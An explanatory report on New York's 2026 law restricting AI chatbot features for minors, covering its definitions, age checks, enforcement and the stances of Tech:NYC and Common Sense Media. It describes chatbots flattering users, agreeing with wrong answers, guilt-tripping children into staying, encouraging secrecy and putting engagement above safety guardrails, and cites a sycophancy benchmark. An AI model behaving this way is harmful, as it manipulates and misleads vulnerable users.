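# Tech:NYC and Common Sense Media on New York's 2026 chatbot law for minors

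## What does New York's chatbot law require?

On Wednesday 28 October 2026, New York governor Kathy Hochul signed a law (S9051B in the state Senate, A10379C in the Assembly) that limits what AI chatbots may do with children. Chatbots are programs such as ChatGPT that answer users in ordinary language. From 1 January 2027, companies may not offer users under 18 a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features, which range from output promoting suicide to flattery. Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026) and the Associated Press report in ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), give the day of the signing as Wednesday, and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* gives the date as the 28th. Gioino's *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (2026) gives the day as Tuesday.

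Tech:NYC, a technology industry group whose members include Google and Meta, objects that the law is vague enough to raise free-speech problems and may force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, helped develop the bill, and its head, Jim Steyer, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country."

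Anyone who wants to judge between them has to start with the text, which is short. It fills less than five printed pages.

### Which chatbots, and who answers for them

The law adds a new Article 48 to New York's General Business Law. Its full wording is in print 9051-B of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Almost everything in it depends on the term "covered AI companion", whose definition has three parts. The product must be a generative AI system, meaning software that produces new text, sound or images based on patterns in the data it learned from. People must be able to use it in ordinary language, written or spoken. It must also provide "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs."

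The word "companion" is misleading, because that definition doesn't mention friendship. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini fits all three parts. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that this is only a reading of the text, since no court or regulator has yet applied the definition to a product. But the bill's history and exemptions strongly support that reading. Print 9051-A, the previous version of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), used the same words to define an "advanced chatbot" before the last amendment changed the label. The law also exempts some customer service bots, which would not need an exemption if Article 48 applied only to chatbots designed as friends.

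The duties fall on the "operator", the person or company that provides the chatbot to the user, including its affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, but Brinsa points out that a company that licenses someone else's model for its own chatbot is an operator too. Print 9051-A had a separate category for developers who create a chatbot without necessarily offering it to the public. The final text has no such category, which should reduce the burden on firms that only supply models to others.

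Article 48 protects users in New York State. If the user is physically elsewhere, the conduct counts as wholly outside the state, so a teenager from Buffalo is not protected while on a school trip to Toronto.

### The twelve unsafe features

Each item on the list is a "design feature" of the chatbot that does one of the following "at any point" during an exchange with a user. The statute lists the items from (a) to (l) without grouping them. This report groups them only to make them easier to read.

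| Group | Letter | The feature in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a person or friend | (a) | Output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, is alive or has human emotions |
| | (b) | Output that states or implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority over the user |
| | (g) | Deceiving minors about the fact that the chatbot is a machine and does not feel |
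| | (h) | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general identifies them by regulation |
| Emotional pull | (c) | Output framed as the chatbot's own opinion or as an emotional appeal, whether or not the user asked for it |
| | (d) | Flattery or sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising the user whether or not that is warranted |
| | (e) | Uninvited questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct answer |
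| | (k) | Output that puts keeping the user engaged above the chatbot's own safety guardrails |
| Memory | (f) | Use of information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session |
| Dangerous content | (i) | Output that endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or the abuse or illegal use of alcohol or drugs |
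| | (j) | Encouragement to keep the conversations secret, to withdraw from other people, or not to seek help from professionals or suitable adults |
| | (l) | Output that is, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |

Item (c) applies to "prompted or unprompted" output, so even if a 14-year-old asks which of two poems is better, the chatbot may not answer that it prefers the second. Item (e) is less strict, because it allows a chatbot to respond to feelings that the user has raised.

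The memory rule in item (f) sets a twelve-hour limit and a session limit, and the session limit often makes the twelve-hour limit irrelevant. If a boy mentions at four o'clock that his parents are separating, closes the chat, and opens a new one ten minutes later, the chatbot may not use the remark because it belongs to a previous session. Article 48 does not define a session. It also does not forbid the operator to store the remark, since the ban covers only its use.

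The definition of "deceptive as to minors" used in item (g) is demanding. Output meets it by having a "capacity or tendency" to deceive, so the state need not find a child whom the chatbot actually fooled. The definition also takes into account "credulous and unthinking minors", who are easier to deceive than the average 16-year-old.

Item (h) lets the attorney general add to the list. On the most natural reading, it forbids nothing until a regulation names a feature. But the phrase about regulations comes at the end of the item, so someone could argue that it applies only to the deceptive features. In that case, any feature that simulates companionship would be unlawful as soon as the law takes effect.

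The list also changed on its way through the legislature. An early draft appears to have banned chatbots from using "I", "me" and "my", since The Business Council, a New York employers' association, objected to such a ban in its 9 May memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026). The ban was gone by print 9051-A. The final amendment removed output that facilitates "substantial physical harm to others" from item (i). In the version Hochul signed, item (i) covers a chatbot that helps a teenager plan to hurt himself, but not one that helps him plan to hurt a classmate. The second chatbot has an unsafe feature only if another item applies.

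### How the age rule works

The law defines a "minor" as anyone under 18 and a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator *actually knows* to be a minor, which is a much smaller group.

Section 1801 then makes it unlawful to provide unsafe features to any user in New York unless two conditions both hold. The user must not be a covered minor. The operator must also have established this by an approved method of age assurance, the general name for ways of finding out whether a user is a minor, from checking an identity document to estimating age. The effect is easiest to see with a few users:

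- A 15-year-old has told the operator her age. She is a covered minor, so the operator may not offer her the features.
- Another 15-year-old has told nobody her age and the operator has not checked. She is not a covered minor, because the operator does not know. The second condition fails, though, and the answer is the same.
- A 40-year-old whom the operator has not checked is in exactly her position. He gets the version for children.
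- A 40-year-old passes an approved check. Both conditions hold and he can have the features.
- A 16-year-old slips through an approved check as an adult. The operator does not know, so it has not broken the law. If it later finds out, it must withdraw the features.

An unchecked user, in other words, counts as a child. LaCasse and most other reporters describe this as a duty to verify ages.

If the 16-year-old in the last case tells the chatbot what grade she is in, the chatbot's logs will contain her approximate age. But it is unclear whether the operator has actual knowledge of her age if no employee has read the logs. Article 48 has no definition of actual knowledge that would settle this.

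The Business Council argued that the age rule contradicts itself. Under an actual-knowledge standard, it said, a company owes special duties only to users it knows are minors, so the law should not also require the company to check every user's age. It cited two laws that do not require universal age checks, California's SB 243 and New York's earlier law on AI companions.

The text partly supports this. The two conditions don't contradict each other. Both must be met, and requiring actual knowledge still protects an operator whom a child has deceived. But the drafting is clumsy. Read literally, the second condition requires the operator to determine that the user is "not a covered minor", meaning not someone it already knows to be under 18. An operator that knew nothing about any of its users could easily claim to have done that. Section 1804 rules out this reading because it calls for a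 determination of the user's "minor or adult status".

The Council is right that, in practice, operators still have to check adults under the actual-knowledge standard, even though companies usually want such a standard so that they can avoid those checks. The Council was writing about an earlier draft, print 9051-A, but this part of its objection still applies because the two conditions in section 1801 are the same in the final text.

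Its description of the rule as a "universal age verification mandate" overstates section 1801. An operator could comply with that section without checking ages by switching off all twelve features for everyone in New York, though it may not be able to reliably stop a chatbot from flattering people. Section 1804 again complicates this, because an operator "must make available more than one age assurance method", with no exception for operators that have removed the features. Section 1804 probably governs how to carry out a check when one is necessary, but a cautious lawyer would still want the attorney general to confirm that.

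### What counts as an age check

The approved methods are those New York permits under Article 45 of the same General Business Law (the state's law on addictive social media feeds for minors) and any rules the attorney general makes under Article 48. Where such rules are not in effect, the fallback in section 1804 requires that the method reasonably guard against circumvention and keep the retention of personal information reasonably low.

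Under the fallback rules, an operator may rely on a user's self-declaration of age only if the user declares that he is a minor, so a ticked box marked "I am over 18" is not enough to treat him as an adult.

The operator must also offer a choice of methods, at least one of which must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. News reports tend to mention only the first alternative. The second seems to allow an operator to require an identity document for every method, as long as one method has an outside firm check the document and pass on only the result. Print 9051-A required only one method.

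Operators may use the information they collect for an age check only for that purpose, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless state or federal law requires them to keep it. The law has no clause on whether they must also delete the result, such as a record that an account belongs to an adult. If they must, users might have to prove their age repeatedly, and operators would have little evidence to show the attorney general that they had checked. Letting operators keep the result is more workable, since users would prove their age only once, and regulators would probably choose that reading.

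### The exemptions

Section 1801 lifts the ban for a chatbot that an operator makes available *solely* for one of three purposes:

- customer service, including information about a business's products and the customer's account, if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics;
- "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", again only if the chatbot cannot respond on topics outside that purpose;
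- internal use by a business, or the productivity of its employees.

The condition about other topics limits the exemption most. A bank's chatbot that can discuss only the customer's account is exempt. If the bank uses a general-purpose model instead, and a customer can get it to talk about his divorce, the chatbot is no longer exempt, even if the bank never intended that use. General-purpose assistants do not qualify for the first two exemptions.

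The exemption for research and technical assistance was added late, as Print 9051-A had only the other two. Makers of learning tools are most likely to rely on this exemption, since none of the three mentions schools, tutoring or education by name. The final amendment loosened the customer service exemption slightly by no longer requiring the chatbot to give only direct responses to prompts. It also removed state and local government agencies from the internal-use exemption, but this may not affect them because the final definition of an operator does not mention public bodies either.

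### Enforcement, and the price of a violation

Only the attorney general can sue under Article 48. The office may act on a complaint or on its own initiative, and it may move against a company that is about to break the law as well as one that already has. It can ask a court for:

- an order to stop, which according to the Associated Press could mean shutting the chatbot down;
- the return of money or property, and damages;
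- the surrender of profits from the violation, which includes destroying "unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained in such data";
- civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

A large developer may worry more about the power to have algorithms destroyed than about the penalty, because a language model is an algorithm trained on data and is expensive to replace. It is hard to tell how often the power could apply. An obvious candidate would be a model that a company had secretly trained on age-check documents. It is less clear whether the power would cover a model trained on conversations between a child and a chatbot with forbidden features, since Article 48 does not explain when data count as unlawfully obtained.

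Injured users have no right to sue under the article. An earlier version gave them one, with punitive damages and, in some self-harm cases, a presumption that the chatbot had caused the harm. The Business Council attacked that provision at length and asked for enforcement by the attorney general alone, which the article now provides. The article does not include the grace period the council also wanted, in which a company acting in good faith could correct a mistake before facing penalties.

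Companies cannot use their terms of service to make users waive the law or bear the liability themselves. A court must hold affiliated companies liable together if they purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. The attorney general must run a website where the public can report suspected violations, and may make any rules needed to carry out and enforce the law. This rule-making power took effect immediately so that rules could be ready by January. If a court strikes down one clause, the others remain in force.

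The article sets a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation but doesn't define "violation". Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 1,000 users under 18 in New York, and the operator has never checked their ages. In one month, each of them has five conversations with the chatbot, and it gives four flattering replies in each conversation. If the design feature itself is the violation, the operator owes at most $25,000. If there is one violation per child, the maximum is $25 million. Counting each conversation gives 5,000 violations and a maximum of $125 million, and counting each reply gives 20,000 violations and a maximum of $500 million.

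These figures are maximums, and a court could set a far lower penalty, but the maximum for the same month of conduct varies by a factor of 20,000 depending on how violations are counted. Section 1801 forbids an operator to provide unsafe features "to a covered user". The singular suggests a count by user, which gives some support to the middle of that range. But Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, has asked whether a single unexpected output could create liability. If it could, a count by reply becomes harder to rule out. The attorney general could reduce the uncertainty by regulation.

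### The earlier law and the dates

Article 48 leaves in place an older and narrower law, Article 47, which has been in force since 5 November 2025. Article 47 applies to systems that simulate a lasting human relationship, and it protects adults as well as children. According to a summary by the law firm Manatt, *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, so the maximum for a 30-day month is clearly $450,000.

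Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the law. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* reported that the Senate passed it unanimously on 4 June 2026, and the Assembly did the same the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). The final text gives operators until 1 January 2027 to prepare, a little over nine weeks from the signing, whereas print 9051-A would have given them 180 days, until late April. The January date is in some doubt because Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June 2027 instead. Bot Mutiny also noted that the Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo. In New York, such memos sometimes record changes that the governor and the legislature have agreed to make after the signing.

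## What did Tech:NYC and Common Sense Media say, and what is each group's stake?

Tech:NYC thinks the law is deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group says that companies might have to restrict coding assistants as well as tutoring and homework tools, and that the law's vague wording raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. Brinsa paraphrases the statement and names no spokesperson. On 30 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported a very similar warning in a subheading of *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, crediting it only to "a tech industry group".

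The two reports differ on how much damage the law would do. Brinsa writes that companies might restrict their tools, which could mean something as mild as a tutoring tool not retaining what a pupil told it last week. Stanciuc writes in a subheading that the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring tools, which sounds like losing them altogether. It is fairer to attribute the milder version to Tech:NYC, since only Brinsa names the group.

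The statement makes two complaints. The first is that the law is *vague*, meaning that a company cannot tell in advance what it forbids. As Brinsa reports it, the free-speech concern is based on this vagueness. The second is that the law is *overbroad*, meaning that it reaches products or speech beyond the harm it is meant to prevent. Brinsa does not attribute that word to Tech:NYC, but the warning about tutoring is a complaint of this kind.

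Breadth and vagueness are separate faults. The ban on chatbot opinions plainly covers a tutor that tells a pupil which of two essays it prefers, so any problem there is breadth. Few people would object to the aim of the ban on flattery, but a company may struggle to say when "good work" becomes flattery. Neither Brinsa nor Stanciuc's subheading identifies which of the twelve features would stop a chatbot from teaching algebra.

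### Tech:NYC's members and record

Google and Meta, both members of Tech:NYC, run general-purpose chatbots, Gemini and Meta AI, that the law very probably covers. From January they will have to withhold the twelve features from every New York user whose age they have not checked. If they don't, they face penalties that nobody can yet calculate with confidence. Complying may also make their products less attractive. Brinsa notes that many product teams have treated simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and memory of what users confided earlier as selling points.

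Smaller companies have their own reasons to object. A start-up that licenses its model from another company would probably find age checks harder to pay for than Google would.

Tech:NYC does not oppose every AI law. On 19 December 2025 Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to write safety plans and alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours. The tech industry had opposed the bill, according to the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). But Hochul had reworked it before signing to more closely resemble a California law, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York to require ‘warning labels’ for social media*.

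Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result the same day. Julie Samuels, its president and chief executive, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked the governor for her leadership. Patchwork policy means that states have different rules, and companies have to meet each state's rules separately.

New York's chatbot law adds to the patchwork of state rules. California's new chatbot law, SB 1119, generally requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, assess risks and submit to independent audits, while New York bans twelve features outright. Brinsa expects that companies operating in both states will have to meet two different kinds of requirement with a single compliance programme.

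Tech:NYC's objection is therefore consistent with what Samuels said ten months earlier, so it is harder to dismiss as an argument invented for the occasion. The objection also serves the commercial interest of the group's members equally well, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than two.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the audit requirements in September, ABC News reported, so New York's legislators had no finished Californian model to copy in June. Hochul could have sought changes before she signed in October, as she had with the RAISE Act. She may have done so, if the approval memo on the Senate's page records a deal to amend the law. The attorney general also has rules to write. Tech:NYC's complaint could still affect how the law works, even though the group failed to stop it from being enacted.

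Samuels had commented on another child-safety proposal in March 2026, a moratorium on selling toys with AI chatbots. Route Fifty's *New York lawmaker wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026) quotes her as saying that protecting children online is critical, but that the state should start with a comprehensive data privacy law that more targeted proposals could then build on.

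There is a decent case for that order, since a toy that listens to a child collects personal data, and Samuels said that New York had no general rules on such data. That order would also suit the industry, because a comprehensive privacy law would probably take longer to pass than a moratorium on one kind of toy, and the toys would stay on sale in the meantime.

### What Common Sense Media said

James Steyer, founder and chief executive of Common Sense Media, spoke for the group when the legislature passed the bill and again when Hochul signed it. In the group's June statement (Common Sense Media, 2026), he called the bill "nation-leading" and a model for other states. He warned that a chatbot that starts as a "homework helper" can soon draw a child into a sexualised relationship or coach the child towards suicide, and he accused technology companies of treating children as guinea pigs.

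In October, Steyer told the Associated Press that the law was the strongest of its kind in the country, a claim Assemblymember Bores also made at the signing. Yanes quotes a second statement in which Steyer said AI companies offer features that are "dangerous, and even deadly, for kids and teens." He called this "reckless endangerment of our children" and said New York would now outlaw those features.

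In the remarks the Associated Press printed, Steyer gave no standard for "strongest". He also did not mention in his published remarks that adults will have to prove their age to use the unrestricted product. That omission is important because the age rule burdens millions of people whom the law is not meant to protect.

His "homework helper" is the kind of product Tech:NYC wants to keep available. Common Sense Media gave its reason for regulating such products in *Advanced AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet on the bill for legislators. The group wrote that many young people use AI companions, but even more use general-purpose chatbots, which can cause the same types of harm. It argued that a child who starts with schoolwork and later moves on to personal topics is more likely to take the answers as advice from a trusted friend.

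On that view, a law that exempted homework assistants would miss where the trouble often starts. The fact sheet also supports the reading that the law covers assistants such as ChatGPT, since it shows that one of the bill's main backers wanted and expected this. A court does not have to follow an advocacy group's fact sheet, but the legislators who received it probably did not think they were voting only on romantic companion chatbots.

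### Common Sense Media's part in the bill

The Associated Press called Common Sense Media a "watchdog group", and neither its report nor Yanes's mentioned that the group had campaigned for the law. Someone who read only those reports could easily mistake Steyer for a neutral observer.

Common Sense Media said it had worked for more than a year to pass the bill. Steyer described near-daily contact with lawmakers and their staff, and work with Attorney General Letitia James. The group also brought dozens of parents, partner groups and statewide organisations to Albany, the state capital, for two lobby days. Steyer thanked the thousands of parents who had called, emailed or visited. Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) also mentions Common Sense Media among the groups that had been pushing for AI protections.

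It is less clear how much of the wording came from the group. The fact sheet describes the bill as "written in partnership with" James, and Steyer called Gonzalez and Bores its authors. Sacha Haworth, who runs an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said in a statement (The Tech Oversight Project, 2026) that lawmakers, the attorney general and "advocates who put kids first" wrote the bill, but she did not name the advocates. These accounts show that Common Sense Media helped develop the bill and get it passed, but not that the group wrote any particular clause.

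The bill also changed after the group began promoting it. The fact sheet gives a penalty of $5,000 per violation, while the maximum in the signed law is $25,000. The fact sheet also lists a ban on promoting physical harm to others, which the legislature later removed. Steyer praised the signed law in October, but his published remarks mention neither change.

James helped write the bill, so her support is not an outside endorsement either. She and Steyer argued for it in a joint opinion piece in the Albany *Times Union*. Her office now has the sole power to enforce the law and can add features to the banned list.

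Hochul's links with the group are looser. A photograph in BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* shows her speaking at the Common Sense Media Summit on 28 October, the day of the signing. Gioino reported that her office cited the group's survey of teenagers' use of AI companions when it announced the law. This citation is not independent support for the survey's findings, because the governor's office was repeating figures from a group that wanted the law.

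Hochul also had a political interest in the bill. She signed it a week before Election Day, and according to Gioino, she had made reining in large technology companies a central part of her re-election campaign.

### What Common Sense Media has at stake

Common Sense Media is a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, publishes research and lobbies for legislation. The law would not require it to redesign a chatbot or pay a penalty, so its interest differs from Google's. Its reputation depends partly on whether the law works. Steyer called the bill a huge victory and a model for other states, so he would find it awkward to admit in a year that the law had made chatbots worse at helping with homework. Public concern about chatbots also makes the group's ratings and advice more useful to parents.

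Common Sense Media also has interests on the other side. It says its resources reach more than 1.4 million educators and over 100,000 schools worldwide, so it has reason to care if pupils lose a useful tool.

Common Sense Media has also worked with OpenAI, one of the companies that the law regulates. In January 2024 the two announced a partnership to produce AI guidelines and educational materials for young people, parents and teachers. In January 2026 they announced that they would jointly back a California ballot measure on children's AI safety, after each had proposed its own. These dealings could make the group gentler with OpenAI, and also better informed about what a chatbot company can realistically change. In New York, the group still backed a law that exposes OpenAI to penalties.

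Both groups could also have a financial stake in the law. Tech:NYC represents companies, some of which will bear the law's costs directly. Common Sense Media's fact sheet and June statement do not name its funders, so a legislator cannot tell from them whether any funder gains from the bill.

### Other supporters and opponents

More than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigned for it alongside the Kids Code Coalition. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, also supported it and called the law "a significant step forward". Melinda Person, president of the state teachers' union, said children need real human connections, but she does not mention tutoring tools in the remarks Yanes quotes. The Business Council opposed the bill in May, calling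 its definition of a chatbot overly broad, Bloomberg Government reported.

### How much should a stake count?

A group's stake in a law is a reason to check its claims, because people with something to gain tend to choose the facts that help them, but having a stake doesn't make a claim false. Google would benefit from a narrower law, but the ban on chatbot opinions covers the same sentences no matter who objects to it. Similarly, Common Sense Media's work on the bill does not make New York's law any weaker than California's.

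Tech:NYC's warning needs particular care because its members would help decide whether it comes true. If Google withdrew a tutoring feature from New York teenagers in January, the law might have forced it to, or Google might have found withdrawal cheaper than a redesign. Outsiders would struggle to tell which, and either would seem to confirm the warning. Google's engineers do know more than most legislators about what a redesign would involve, so their views shouldn't be ignored. It would help to ask any company in this position which clause forces the restriction, and whether it could keep the tool by removing one feature.

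Steyer's claim that chatbots are dangerous is harder to check than his claim that the law is the strongest in the country, which anyone can check by comparing the statutes. He said the group based its work on the bill on its own research into teenagers' use of chatbots, and the fact sheet also relies on the group's own testing. Studies by people who did not campaign for the law should therefore carry extra weight.

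Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, speaks for neither group, and her comments partly support both. She told LaCasse that the New York and California laws were the most comprehensive so far. She also said that New York's categories were broadly worded and that it was unclear where ordinary conversation ends and forbidden behaviour begins.

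## Is the law too vague to follow or to survive in court?

A law can be too vague for a company to follow with confidence and still survive in court, because judges tolerate a good deal of uncertainty in civil laws. Tech:NYC's complaint is stronger as an argument that the law is hard to follow than as an argument that it would fail in court, and even the stronger argument applies much better to some of the twelve clauses than to others.

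The clauses on dangerous content are fairly easy to apply because the core of each is plain. Clause (i) forbids a chatbot to recommend a method of suicide, which companies can understand without a regulation. Clause (j) forbids a chatbot to encourage a child to keep their conversations secret. Clause (l) takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal criminal law, so lawyers can draw on decades of court decisions, though Congress wrote that definition for images and it fits written descriptions less well. Some cases are still hard to judge, since the same calorie plan might facilitate disordered eating in one 16-year-old wrestler and be ordinary sports advice for another.

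Most of the vagueness comes from four clauses about ordinary conversation. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the version that Hochul signed, defines fourteen terms, including "person", but not flattery, sycophancy, personal opinions or emotional appeals.

### Opinions and emotional appeals: clause (c)

Clause (c) covers output "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions or emotional appeals". The word "framed" makes the clause depend on how the chatbot presents a judgement. A chatbot may not tell a minor "I think the death penalty is wrong", but it may set out the arguments on each side or report what polls show.

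It is harder to tell whether the law covers a bare verdict such as "the second poem is better." The sentence has no "I" in it, but a child who had asked which poem the chatbot preferred would probably take it as the chatbot's own view. "I think the answer is 42" is also unclear, since "I think" usually signals uncertainty. If a company trained its chatbot to drop the phrase without replacing it, the chatbot would sound more certain than it should.

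An emotional appeal such as "please don't log off, I'll be lonely" clearly breaks the clause. Brinsa reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside and make those users feel guilty so that they stay longer. This description is a good guide to what the legislators had in mind.

The clause has no exception, though, for emotional appeals made in the child's own interest. If a chatbot told a suicidal 15-year-old "please don't hurt yourself, your family would be devastated", it would be making an emotional appeal that most parents would welcome. To stay within the law, a cautious company could have the chatbot give a crisis line number in neutral words instead, but the reply would be colder, and it seems unlikely that any legislator wanted that.

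### Flattery and sycophancy: clause (d)

Flattery normally means excessive or insincere praise, so accurate praise should be lawful. A chatbot may tell a pupil that her opening paragraph states the argument clearly, if it does, but it may not call a boy a genius for solving an easy sum or agree that seven times eight is 54 because he insists on it.

"Great question!" falls somewhere between these. Many chatbots open replies this way out of habit, and the phrase is insincere if the question was ordinary, but it has harmed nobody. Encouragement is an even harder case. A good teacher will often praise a discouraged pupil's weak essay a little more than it deserves, and clause (d) sets no threshold below which such kindness stops counting as flattery.

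### Uninvited questions about feelings: clause (e)

Clause (e) covers unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that "go beyond a direct response to a user prompt." A chatbot that opens a session with "how are you feeling today?" violates this clause. If a girl writes that she is miserable about failing maths, the chatbot may acknowledge her feelings, because she raised the subject.

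It is unclear how the clause applies when a child describes events without mentioning feelings. A boy might write that nobody sat with him at lunch again, and then ask for help with chemistry. If the chatbot asks how he is coping, it is responding to something he wrote but going beyond what he asked for. The clause has no exception for checking on a child's welfare, so the company's safest course is to have the chatbot answer the chemistry question and ignore the rest.

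This seems to me a worse defect than the uncertainty about flattery, because if companies overreact to clause (e), some chatbots will ignore early signs of distress, whereas overreacting to clause (d) gives children a drier chatbot.

### Engagement above safety: clause (k)

Clause (k) covers outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. Despite the poor grammar, it applies most clearly when a company has a safeguard that ends a role-play if the user mentions self-harm, but lets the role-play continue because users stay longer. Holding a pupil's attention with a good quiz is lawful because it overrides no safeguard.

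How the clause applies is much less clear when a company has no relevant safeguard. A chatbot that offers "one more story?" to a 13-year-old at one in the morning is plainly encouraging her to stay, but unless the company has a rule about late-night use, the output has nothing to supersede. The clause measures each chatbot against its own guardrails, so a careless company has less to violate than a careful one. An independent minimum standard would have avoided this problem.

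### Is one bad reply a "design feature"?

The uncertainty in all four clauses also depends on the list's opening words, which cover "design features" that produce the forbidden output "at any point" in an exchange. On a narrow reading, one stray compliment is not a feature, and the state would have to show that the company built the chatbot to flatter. On a broad reading, a single reply proves that the feature exists.

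This distinction is hard to apply to language models. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model can end up flattering users without anyone having decided that it should. The attorney general could argue that a company chooses its training method and is responsible for the resulting behavior. I expect a court would find that persuasive for behavior that testing would have revealed, but less so for a reply that appears once in a million conversations.

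### Four replies to a 15-year-old

Consider a 15-year-old in New York whose age the operator knows or has not checked.

| Reply | Likely answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your second paragraph is the strongest, because it answers the obvious objection." | Lawful if the essay deserves it | "I loved it!" suggests human emotion and a personal opinion |
| "If you enjoyed that novel, *The Giver* has similar themes." | Probably lawful, since it gives a reason and claims no personal taste | "It's my favourite" is framed as the chatbot's own opinion |
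| "Are you all right?" | Uncertain. Lawful as a direct answer to a remark about feelings, doubtful if she has only said that she can't sleep | A mention of suicide makes a direct response, including a crisis referral, much easier to defend |
| "I missed you." | Unlawful, as a claim to human emotion and very probably an emotional appeal | "Welcome back" is fine |

A competent team could find lawful versions of the praise, the recommendation and the greeting in an afternoon. Producing them reliably across millions of conversations is more an engineering problem than a problem of vagueness. No rewording removes the doubt about "Are you all right?", because the doubt is over how much a child must disclose before the chatbot may ask.

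### How the wording changed

One of these clauses was originally narrower. In the bill Gonzalez introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), it covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". That wording would have covered a chatbot that praised a girl's plan to stop eating, but not one that said "great question!" The second print, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026), removed the reference to safety, and the final print did not restore it.

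The January print also listed flattery, opinions and questions about feelings as ways to "simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship". A company could have argued that the ban didn't cover a dry opinion about a poem, because such an opinion simulates no companionship. That argument is now much weaker because the second print made each item a separate feature.

Other changes made the text narrower or clearer. Besides banning "I" and "me", the January print would have stopped a chatbot from suggesting that it was any fictional character. The signed text covers only characters that are human, alive or have human emotions.

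In January, the opinion clause covered "personal opinions" without specifying whose. Later prints narrowed it to the chatbot's own opinions, so a chatbot can draft an opinion column in a student's voice. They also broadened it by adding "prompted or unprompted", which rules out the argument that a chatbot may give an opinion when a user asks for one. The wording on uninvited emotional questions did not change, and the engagement clause changed only in its term for the chatbot.

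### What the critics said about the wording

In February, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2026) told the Senate's technology committee that the bill's terms were too subjective for businesses to know in advance whether they complied. Its examples included simulated companionship, flattery and "matters personal to the user". It also pointed out that a ban on encouraging users to "self-isolate" could cover basic public health warnings.

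The point about isolation is correct on a literal reading. If a 15-year-old with Covid asks whether to go to a party and the chatbot tells her to stay away from other people for a few days, it has encouraged her to self-isolate. A court would very likely avoid that result by reading the phrase together with those around it, which concern secrecy and not seeking help. The problem is therefore a poor reason to strike down the law, but it does justify rewording the phrase, which the legislature left unchanged in both later prints.

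CCIA wrote again on 4 June, the day the Senate passed the bill, and added that the restrictions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people and could push minors towards foreign or unregulated companions. On 1 July it asked Hochul for a veto on the same grounds. Both letters quoted the January wording on flattery, including a reference to the user's safety that the legislature had since removed. The mistake weakened CCIA's case, because the text Hochul was considering was broader and vaguer than the one CCIA attacked. CCIA also objected in both letters to the phrase "simulate companionship", which now appears only in clause (h), where the attorney general probably has to name a feature by regulation before the ban applies.

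Justine Gluck, the Future of Privacy Forum analyst, reached a similar view without asking for a veto. She told ABC News that uncertainty about where ordinary responsiveness ends could complicate enforcement, and LaCasse reports her concern that the lack of specific definitions could cause legal confusion. Her criticism carries more weight than CCIA's on this question because she was commenting on the law as signed.

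### Could rules and tests supply the definitions?

Supporters of the law have a good reply to much of this. The attorney general may make any rules necessary to carry out the law. James could define flattery as praise that a reasonable reader would find unwarranted. She could also declare that a brief welfare check counts as a "direct response" when a child describes something distressing. Her office helped write the bill, so it knows what the drafters intended.

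However, rules may fill gaps in a statute but may not contradict it, so it is uncertain whether James could restore the safety condition that the legislature removed. Her office does not appear to have proposed any rules under Article 48 by early December. New York's ordinary procedure includes a public comment period of at least 60 days, so only an emergency rule could be in force by 1 January. The legislature passed the state's law on addictive feeds in 2024, and the attorney general did not finish the rules for it until July 2026.

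Researchers have also made sycophancy easier to measure. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues built a test called ELEPHANT that uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one part of the test, the researchers give a model the same conflict twice, once from each side. Consistent answers should not clear both sides, but the models tested cleared both in 48% of cases.

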